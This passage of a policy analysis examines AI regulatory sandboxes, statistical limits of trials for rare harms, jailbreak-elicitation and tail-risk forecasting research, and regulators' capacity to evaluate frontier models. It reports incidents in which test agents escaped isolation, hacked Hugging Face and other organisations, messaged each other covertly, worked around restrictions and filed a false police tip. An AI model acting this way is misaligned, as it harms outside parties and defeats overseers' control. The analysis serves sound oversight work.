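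Customers of a finished product may not have the choice. In March 2026, nearly two years after publishing its findings, NTNU learned that Microsoft was adding functions to Copilot Chat, a related assistant, in Outlook. The university needed time to assess them for privacy and security, so it told staff to use the assistant only through Teams from 19 March, according to NTNU's *Copilot*. Although NTNU couldn't stop Microsoft's update, it was able to close off some ways of reaching the product.

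### Deciding in advance which changes need a new test

Evidence from a sandbox trial can carry over from one version of a model to the next if the sandbox plan states beforehand which changes are minor, which need a new test, and what result counts as a pass. Medical device regulators call this a predetermined change control plan. It lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the evidence each one needs, and how to return to the old version if something goes wrong.

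NHS England tested the idea by replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.6 in its summarising tool. Before the switch, the team compared the two models and rated each difference by how likely it was to affect the summaries. It saw little risk in most differences, partly because both models came from the same developer, but a few needed watching. The new model could reason at different depths, so the team would have to set a fixed depth. It might also draw more evenly on a long list of extracted passages, which could change what went into a summary. It refused fewer requests, so it might extract passages about overdoses or self-harm that the old model had left out, which a clinician would need to review.

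The team then ran both versions on two weeks of synthetic hospital notes, scored the summaries for qualities such as completeness and readability, and compared the scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible score, the test compares the share of each version's summaries that fall at or below it. It then takes the largest difference between the two shares and checks whether chance could plausibly explain it.

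NHS England had said that a successful change would significantly improve both completeness and groundedness (how well the source notes support the summary) without making any measure significantly worse. The new model, Sonnet 4.6, failed that test as worded. Its summaries were more complete and more concise but harder to read, and groundedness didn't change significantly. Groundedness may have had no room to improve, since it had stayed at the maximum score when the team ran one set of notes 500 times.

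The change plan caught a side effect that nobody had expected, in a fairly short test. It didn't show whether the new version was acceptable, because someone still had to decide whether a fuller summary was worth the loss of readability. NHS England's team in the MHRA's case studies agreed that this took human judgement.

Other parts of the trial weaken the reply further. Completeness scores varied widely across the 500 repeated runs, although the notes were the same, and NHS England doubted that the scores measured completeness properly. It put more trust in a set of 49 questions based on what clinicians expected a good summary to answer. The whole trial also used synthetic notes and involved no working clinicians. The team had planned to study whether users come to rely on the tool too much, but it had neither the time nor an established group of users. A quick retest of a new version on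 stored notes can't answer that question either, because clinicians may check the new summaries less carefully if they look more polished.

Small changes can also add up, so the fifth version of a model might differ greatly from the one in the trial even if each version differs only slightly from the last. NHS England raised this problem but did not solve it. Comparing each new version with the trial version, as well as with the previous one, would partly address it. Even then, the type of change is a poor guide to its importance. The MHRA found that the same technical change could matter in one product and not in another, and that letting clinicians skip a check could matter more than changing the model.

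Britain's draft regulations introduce these plans only for devices that an independent certification body must assess, and they exclude Class I devices. TORTUS is in Class I, and NHS England intends to put its summarising tool there too. Both tools could be updated under a voluntary change plan, but no outside body would have to check whether an update had passed. A sandbox could provide that check during a trial.

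The method works best for products with a narrow purpose. Eye2Gene, whose software looks for inherited eye diseases in retinal scans, found in its AI Airlock workshop that the broader a product's purpose, the harder it is to approve changes in advance. NHS England needed 49 questions to check summaries of hospital notes. The developer of a general-purpose model would need a comparable set of questions for every use, including uses its customers haven't thought of yet, for results about the model to carry over in the same way.

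## What a limited trial misses about rare and severe harms

A sandbox trial of 10,000 sessions can easily miss a serious failure that would happen thousands of times a day once a chatbot is released to everyone. If the chatbot is also an agent that can run code or use websites, it could harm people outside the trial even during the trial.

### What 10,000 clean sessions show

Call the chance of a serious incident in one session p. A session goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent sessions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening:

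(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one trial in 20 would end without an incident.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the incident rate | Daily incidents at that rate, with a billion sessions a day |
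|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A billion is a reasonable round number because people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean trial can't distinguish a safe product from one that fails rarely. If the chatbot failed once in 100,000 sessions, about 90% of 10,000-session trials would record no failures. After release, the same failure rate would cause 10,000 incidents a day.

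The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent. If 100 customers each used the chatbot 100 times and kept asking similar questions, the trial would give much less information than 10,000 independent sessions. In the extreme case, where each customer's sessions either all go well or all go badly, it would give only as much information as 100 independent sessions, and the bound would rise to 3%. The calculation further assumes that the regulator notices every incident. If reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles.

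Finally, the trial has to resemble later use. A sandbox with real customers has an advantage over laboratory tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

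### Why deliberate misuse breaks the calculation

Customers who join a trial of a bank's chatbot mostly want help with their mortgages. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will pick questions that work, repeat them, and perhaps share them with others. Those sessions differ from the ones in the trial and are not independent of one another.

Angell and colleagues measured how much asking a question repeatedly helps to reveal harmful answers. They put 313 harmful questions to five small language models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions.

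The wording of a question also affected the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each question 25 times without any special tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

These were small models, and a rude or prejudiced answer is far from a catastrophe, so the numbers don't carry over to frontier models. But for frontier models too, a bound calculated from ordinary customers' sessions is almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could get.

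### Forecasting failures that never appeared in the trial

The rule of three uses only whether each session went wrong. Researchers can learn more by measuring how likely each question is to produce a bad answer. A question that produces a bad answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually look safe if the tester asks it only once, but it is much more worrying than a question that does so once in a billion.

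Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of questions grows in a fairly regular way as the set gets larger. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test question and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
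2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as one question in 100 or one in 1,000.
3. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. A developer can use it to anticipate a failure that never happened in testing.

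The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 test questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk, the error that matters most for safety, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

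These forecasts are an improvement on counting incidents, but they don't extend from a sandbox to a worldwide release. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they started with, while going from 10,000 sessions to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase. They also assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model. The forecasts therefore account for a larger number of uses much better than for new kinds of use.

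Estimating very small probabilities requires many answers, because it can take thousands to find a harmful one. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed with importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an incident. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

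However, altering the model requires access to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer of a closed model has them, but the startup in Lyon that licenses the model and the startup's regulator don't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that works without looking inside the model, which would suit the startup and its regulator better.

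OpenAI has tried a different approach, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly after release. Across four releases they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, far more than in any sandbox trial described so far.

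When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84% of the time. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

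They also predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's conversations, and they found none. But 0.003% of a billion conversations a day is 30,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. At the same volume, that failure would happen 100 times a day.

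A regulator could still use these methods by having the sandbox plan require the developer to forecast the rate of each known problem before the trial, then comparing the forecasts with the results. If the developer's forecasts for common problems were wrong by a factor of 20, the regulator would have little reason to trust its forecasts for rare ones.

Agents are harder to simulate, because what they do next depends on how real websites and computers respond. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so they had another model imitate those systems' responses. With enough background information, the imitations were so realistic that a model asked to pick the real version did little better than chance. But this protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach the real systems.

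### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's released products because the company wanted to measure what they could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents got onto the internet to look for answers, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

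The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages, so one agent's discovery could help many others. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes independent trials, and a single failure can make the next one much more likely.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

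The false instructions don't fully explain what happened. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, didn't coordinate or hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered a wider range of work. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police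 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Both companies have changed how they test. OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly, and now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

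Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like real use. An agent that will shop on real websites after release has to deal with pages that change, fail or mislead it, and an isolated copy of those websites may contain no such pages. A regulator who insists on complete isolation therefore has less reason to rely on a test that finds no problems.

### Whether the AI Act covers harm during testing

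It is disputed whether OpenAI and Anthropic had any duties under the EU's AI Act when these incidents happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. In the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), Zhang Ying argues that these definitions leave a gap for dangerous models that a developer never releases.

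The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well, even though it involved Hugging Face's real servers.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use, so a company with such a model on the market might have to control the risks of further work on it. This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, which Stan describes as the company's flagship. For the research model that OpenAI never planned to release, the exemption looks hard to overcome. Other laws, including those on hacking and data protection, apply either way.

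The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

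As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could begin in December or slip to January, and that a breach could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

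### Whether a supervised trial would have caught the escape sooner

OpenAI's timeline is evidence that outside supervision would have helped. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and hacking tests resumed after repairs. The internal alarm that led to the discovery came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

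A good sandbox plan could have made any unexpected internet access a reason to stop the test, required the company to report it, and named the person who could approve a restart. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when to raise concerns and who can stop or restart a test. In Anthropic's case, a supervisor who checked the internet connection before the first test might have prevented the incidents.

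But an ordinary sandbox would probably never have included these tests. The EU's sandboxes are for systems on their way to the market, and OpenAI had no plans to release its research model. Even a model that is later released goes through hacking tests like these long before it has customers for a regulator to protect.

Harm can also happen faster than a supervisor receives reports. The agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys on Friday 10 July, and by Sunday they had extensive access to several groups of the company's servers. A case officer who relied on weekly reports would have learned about it on Monday at the earliest. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system existed in some form in July, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests.

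So a regulator would have had to require automated monitoring of every test and check that it was switched on. It would also have needed access to the company's internal research and enough staff to use that access, or perhaps hardware that records a model's actions. It could then plausibly have acted on the warnings from May. A standard product trial would have started too late and covered the wrong model.

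### What a clean trial justifies

A clean trial can justify a somewhat larger release of the same product for the same use. After 10,000 sessions without an incident, the developer might expand to 100,000. If the true incident rate were at the upper bound of 0.03%, the larger release would produce about 30 incidents. If the incidents are cases of bad mortgage advice, the bank can find the affected customers and compensate them. If the 100,000 sessions also produce no incidents, the bound falls to 0.003%, and the next stage could have a million sessions with the same worst case of about 30 incidents. Each stage tests whether the product still works as more kinds of people use it, and the developer can stop between stages.

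The same approach doesn't work where even one incident would be too many. At a billion sessions a day, ruling out a rate above one incident a day would take about 3 billion sessions without an incident, and even then the result wouldn't be reliable evidence about attackers. Before a model that might cause catastrophic harm is released, a regulator would need to know whether it has the dangerous ability, whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them, and whether an agent can escape the environments it's meant to stay in. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could get through a trial with ordinary customers without an incident, because none of them asked for that help.

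## Whether regulators can evaluate frontier models

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an authority has to ask it for help, try to get past its refusals and work out whether its answers would work in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, does this routinely. But AISI has no regulatory power, and the authorities that run sandboxes mostly supervise products much narrower than a frontier model.

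### What an evaluation takes

Suppose a developer brings an unreleased model into a sandbox and tells the authority that the model will refuse to help with weapons. To check this, the authority has to get access to the model, test it, attack its safeguards and interpret the results. If the results are bad enough, it has to stop the trial.

With an ordinary account, officials would see only what a customer sees. They also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or just declines to use it. Tracing a fault may require the model's written reasoning or details of its training. If the authority runs the model on its own computers, it has to protect the model's weights, which are very valuable, from theft. If it uses the developer's computers instead, the developer may be able to see every question officials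 put to the model.

To get access, regulators also need either legal power or the developer's goodwill. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In Britain and the United States, developers give access voluntarily. Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the US that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model it had held back because of its hacking ability, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks after the release.

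That last detail comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has also estimated the cost of evaluation at CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the federal government. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, its $24.6 million for developing tests and standards would pay for about 70 people, and its $13.7 million for running tests and following the field would pay for about 39. Computing power would add 8% to the bill for staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million a year.

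Those figures are for a well-equipped national centre that also does other work, such as tracking foreign AI. A sandbox authority supervising one trial could manage with fewer people, especially if someone else had already built the tests.

IFP expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates. This looks optimistic for tests of hacking ability. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Once the best models pass a test, evaluators can learn little from it about how much more dangerous the next model is.

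A model's test score depends on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. Evaluators have to try several set-ups to find out what the model can do at its best, so a team short of time will tend to underestimate the model's abilities.

Testing whether a model can help someone build weapons may also require security clearance, since governments classify some of the relevant knowledge. IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security. A data protection authority would need a similar partner, and its staff might need clearance just to read the results.

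The only way to judge safeguards is to attack them. AISI has a red team, specialists who play the attacker and use software to send a model thousands of questions. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a weakness, but an attack can fail either because the safeguards are strong or because the attackers are unskilled. An authority with little skill would therefore tend to approve models it should reject.

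Interpreting the results can take longer than producing them. According to IFP, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. They may find that it passed a test by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty. NHS England had a similar problem in the AI Airlock, when its automated scores barely changed in response to an invented disease. For questions about weapons, a specialist also has to judge how much an answer would help, because a recipe with a missing step might be useless to a beginner but enough for a trained biologist.

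To stop a sandbox trial, a regulator needs legal authority and someone on duty. Article 57 of the AI Act lets a national authority suspend a trial if nothing else would reduce a serious risk. Staff also need to be available outside office hours, since the break-in at Hugging Face unfolded over a weekend. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five employees once holidays and illness are included.

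An evaluation can be quick if the staff and tests are ready. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, although it may have had access before the announcement. An authority that had to hire evaluators first could easily finish after the model's release.

### What the authorities have

The three bodies with the clearest responsibility for evaluating frontier models differ greatly in size and power.

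| Body | Staff | Funding | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 | From the EU budget | Can demand documents and access to models, and impose fines |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None |
| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year | None |

The AI Office may have grown slightly since July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from late September that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people and was still building the technical knowledge it needed. IFP's budget would pay for about as many people just to run tests and follow the field. The AI Office's staff also have to enforce the law, and a Union-level sandbox would add to their work. In September, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the team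 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the three. It has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and in October the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it spent that evenly over three years, for example, its yearly budget would rise from £66 million to £106 million.

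Even AISI can't match the pay at AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of almost 29% of salary. Some of them turned down offers worth millions of dollars.

CAISI's budget is less clear. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and half of a two-year, $10 million government loan brought that year's total to about $15 million. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $26 million for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times' report, so Britain already spends roughly as much on AISI as IFP thinks CAISI needs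 for all its assigned work.

Congress may increase CAISI's budget, but probably not by that much. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

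CAISI is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. It has had trouble keeping its leaders. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If AISI has around 100 staff and CAISI has less than a third of that, those three make up about a tenth or more of CAISI's staff. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

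Some people quoted by ABC News think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money. Others worry that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry. An evaluation is much less useful to a sandbox if the authority can't say openly that a model failed.

### National authorities in the EU

Most EU countries were far from ready to supervise a frontier model in spring 2026 because they had no working sandbox. In May, Spain was the only one of the 27 member states that had one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Its sandbox had opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems.

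The best breakdown of the other countries is an older count, made by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern in August 2025 and cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. Five states were setting up sandboxes, four had said they intended to, and 16 hadn't announced any plans. With Spain, that accounts for 26 of the 27 member states, so one is missing. Some of the 16 may have made progress by the spring without opening a sandbox.

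Part of the delay was the Commission's fault. It had not yet adopted the common rules for sandboxes, so each country had to design its own while also recruiting and training staff. Each had to decide, for example, how realistic the tests should be and how a company should leave the sandbox. The common rules have existed since November, but the member states still have to find the staff.

The number of projects that national sandboxes accept gives a rough idea of their capacity. Norway's data protection authority and Britain's AI Airlock take only a handful a year, and the participants do much of the testing. The Airlock ran short of time even with narrow products. Evaluating a frontier model for biological, hacking and other risks could take up all of such an authority's time and still not be thorough.

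Countries also divide skill and power between different bodies. Britain's sandbox regulators can supervise a medical or financial product, but the people who know how to attack a frontier model work at AISI. In the EU, the AI Office has the power over models but few evaluators to lend to national sandboxes. Britain could solve much of its problem by lending AISI's staff to a sandbox, while the EU would have to hire more evaluators.

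### Learning from the company under supervision

An authority without its own tests will probably ask the developer for some, because the developer knows the model best, already has the software to run it, and can explain strange results. The authority then learns how to evaluate models from the company it is supposed to evaluate.

Governments have openly accepted some of this dependence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and has public bodies check their work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, defends this approach partly because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. It also argues that California needs stronger evaluation arrangements. Without them, officials could check that a company had filed its documents but not whether the documents were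 accurate.

The AI Office has also started with documents, through the August requests that Mätzler discusses in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is a sensible way for a small team to begin, but what the Office learns will depend on the questions it sends developers, and knowing what to ask takes expertise.

Officials who rely on a developer for information can be misinformed even if the developer doesn't lie. Competition gives companies a reason to keep information secret, and IFP describes the briefings that US policymakers receive as infrequent, high-level and sanitised. The company may also be mistaken, as OpenAI was when it resumed its hacking tests despite the warning signs from May. Officials who had learned from OpenAI which behaviour was normal and which was alarming might well have made the same mistake.

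Even AISI depends on developers for some information. It says that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers aren't told how leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not their training methods. In that case, AISI could show that a model had a dangerous ability but might have to ask the developer how the model acquired it.

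Dependence on the developer matters less when the authority can find problems the developer missed. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer. They list none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. A sandbox authority could check its own independence by keeping some tests secret from the developer and counting the problems they reveal that the developer hadn't reported.

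### Ways to get outside help

Independent evaluators could do the testing for an authority that can't hire enough people. Under a draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee organisations that audit models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. An auditor that depends on developers for business has a reason not to be too strict, and the authority still needs enough expertise to spot a bad audit. The auditors would also compete with AI companies for the same few specialists.

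Sharing a testing service would spare each country from building its own. AISI already publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a small authority could start with that rather than write its own. The AI Act also provides for EU testing facilities that can give authorities technical advice. But authorities would have to queue for a shared service, and it may not be available when a trial goes wrong. Sharing test questions widely also makes them more likely to end up in a model's training data, which would make a good score unreliable.

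Expert panels cost less. The AI Act gives the AI Office a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn it about systemic risks. Such a panel could tell a sandbox authority whether its tests were sensible, or explain why two evaluators disagreed. But its members have other jobs, so they can't spend weeks attacking a model or monitor a trial overnight. People who know frontier models well have often worked for a developer, and excluding all of them would make the panel less knowledgeable.

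Secondments, in which staff move to an authority temporarily, bring in experience faster than training does. Some AISI employees describe their work as a tour of duty. IFP suggests that other agencies could lend people to CAISI, but regards this as a stopgap. Seconded staff take most of what they know with them when they leave, and someone who expects to return to an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, but a junior evaluator can't so easily remove a conflict that comes from a future job.

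Authorities could also charge developers for supervision, just as the FCA charges financial firms compulsory fees to fund its work. The fees could pay for more evaluators, but evaluators would still be hard to find. Because there are few frontier developers, the authority would depend on a handful of companies for much of its income. Compulsory fees limit the risk from this dependence, because a company can't stop paying after a bad evaluation.

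Voluntary support carries a greater risk. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support CAISI's parent institute, although it thinks taxpayers should fund the core work. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new public biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, while the government invests £100 million. The conflict is limited because the laboratory's job is to detect biological threats, but an authority that judged those companies' models would find it hard to defend accepting a gift of that size.

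### Whether regulators should learn in a sandbox

Supporters of sandboxes would answer much of this by saying that regulators become skilled by running trials. The Regulatory Review sets out their argument that officials can watch an AI system in use, see where risks appear and adjust the rules accordingly, instead of writing them in the abstract. In the EU, national authorities must also send the AI Office yearly reports on incidents and lessons learned, so a country that has never supervised a certain product can learn from another's experience.

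The best European evidence for this view comes from Spain, where the authority followed its first trials with guidelines in December 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. British officials also learned things from the AI Airlock that they could hardly have learned from documents, such as how often a note-taking tool strays from its purpose. But these lessons were about particular products. Officials can learn a lot about record-keeping and human oversight from twelve high-risk systems and still not know how to get a weapons recipe out of a model.

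Critics reply that an authority must be competent before it lets a company experiment on the public. Some argue that the FCA's sandbox made firms look legitimate without dealing with risks to the wider financial system. The World Bank, in a study of financial sandboxes cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service, warned that extra bureaucracy and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Neither point proves that an inexperienced authority would cause harm in an AI trial. A stronger reason for concern is that weak red teams make safeguards look strong, and an inexperienced authority might likewise not know it was making mistakes.

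AISI's history supports part of each argument. The British government announced it in November 2023, and by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It did this without running a sandbox, so regulators don't need one to learn how to evaluate frontier models. But AISI's staff learned partly by working on real models, as supporters of sandboxes would expect. They also had a large budget and colleagues who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which most sandbox authorities lack.

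The critics' position also has a drawback. If an authority stays out until it has enough experts, the developer will probably test and release its model anyway, with no regulator watching. A few inexperienced officials who could read incident reports and ask questions would be better than none.

Much of the danger comes from what the authority gives the developer in return. Observing a trial commits the authority to little. Protecting the developer from fines, or stating in an exit report that its safeguards are adequate, could encourage customers and other regulators to rely on a judgement that the authority couldn't make. An authority with three or four evaluators could therefore reasonably supervise the bank's mortgage assistant and ask to observe tests of the underlying model, but it should leave judging the model's weapons safeguards to a body that has tried to break them.

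## Government testing before release compared with a sandbox

Governments already test frontier models before release, but outside sandboxes. In this pre-deployment testing, officials or their contractors evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities and attack its safeguards. Britain and the United States rely on developers to volunteer their models. The EU can demand access to a model, but its law doesn't require developers to wait for a government test before releasing it.

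### Testing by invitation in Britain

A British test starts when a developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model. AISI mainly tests whether the model could help someone hack computer systems or make biological weapons, and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. The tests have no fixed schedule, but outside testing of a major model can take several weeks. AISI publishes some of its findings, as it did for Mythos, and developers describe others in the documents they release with a model.

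A bad test result has no legal effect. AISI can warn the developer and ministers, but it can't delay the release. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to require access to a model or to halt its deployment.

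The first of those two gaps had already mattered before the committee published its report in November. In September, AISI was reportedly not going to get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). If both accounts are right, AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

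*MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked developers in early December for testing before release. She argued that nobody can recall a released model. That is true of models people can download. A developer can still switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo harm already done.

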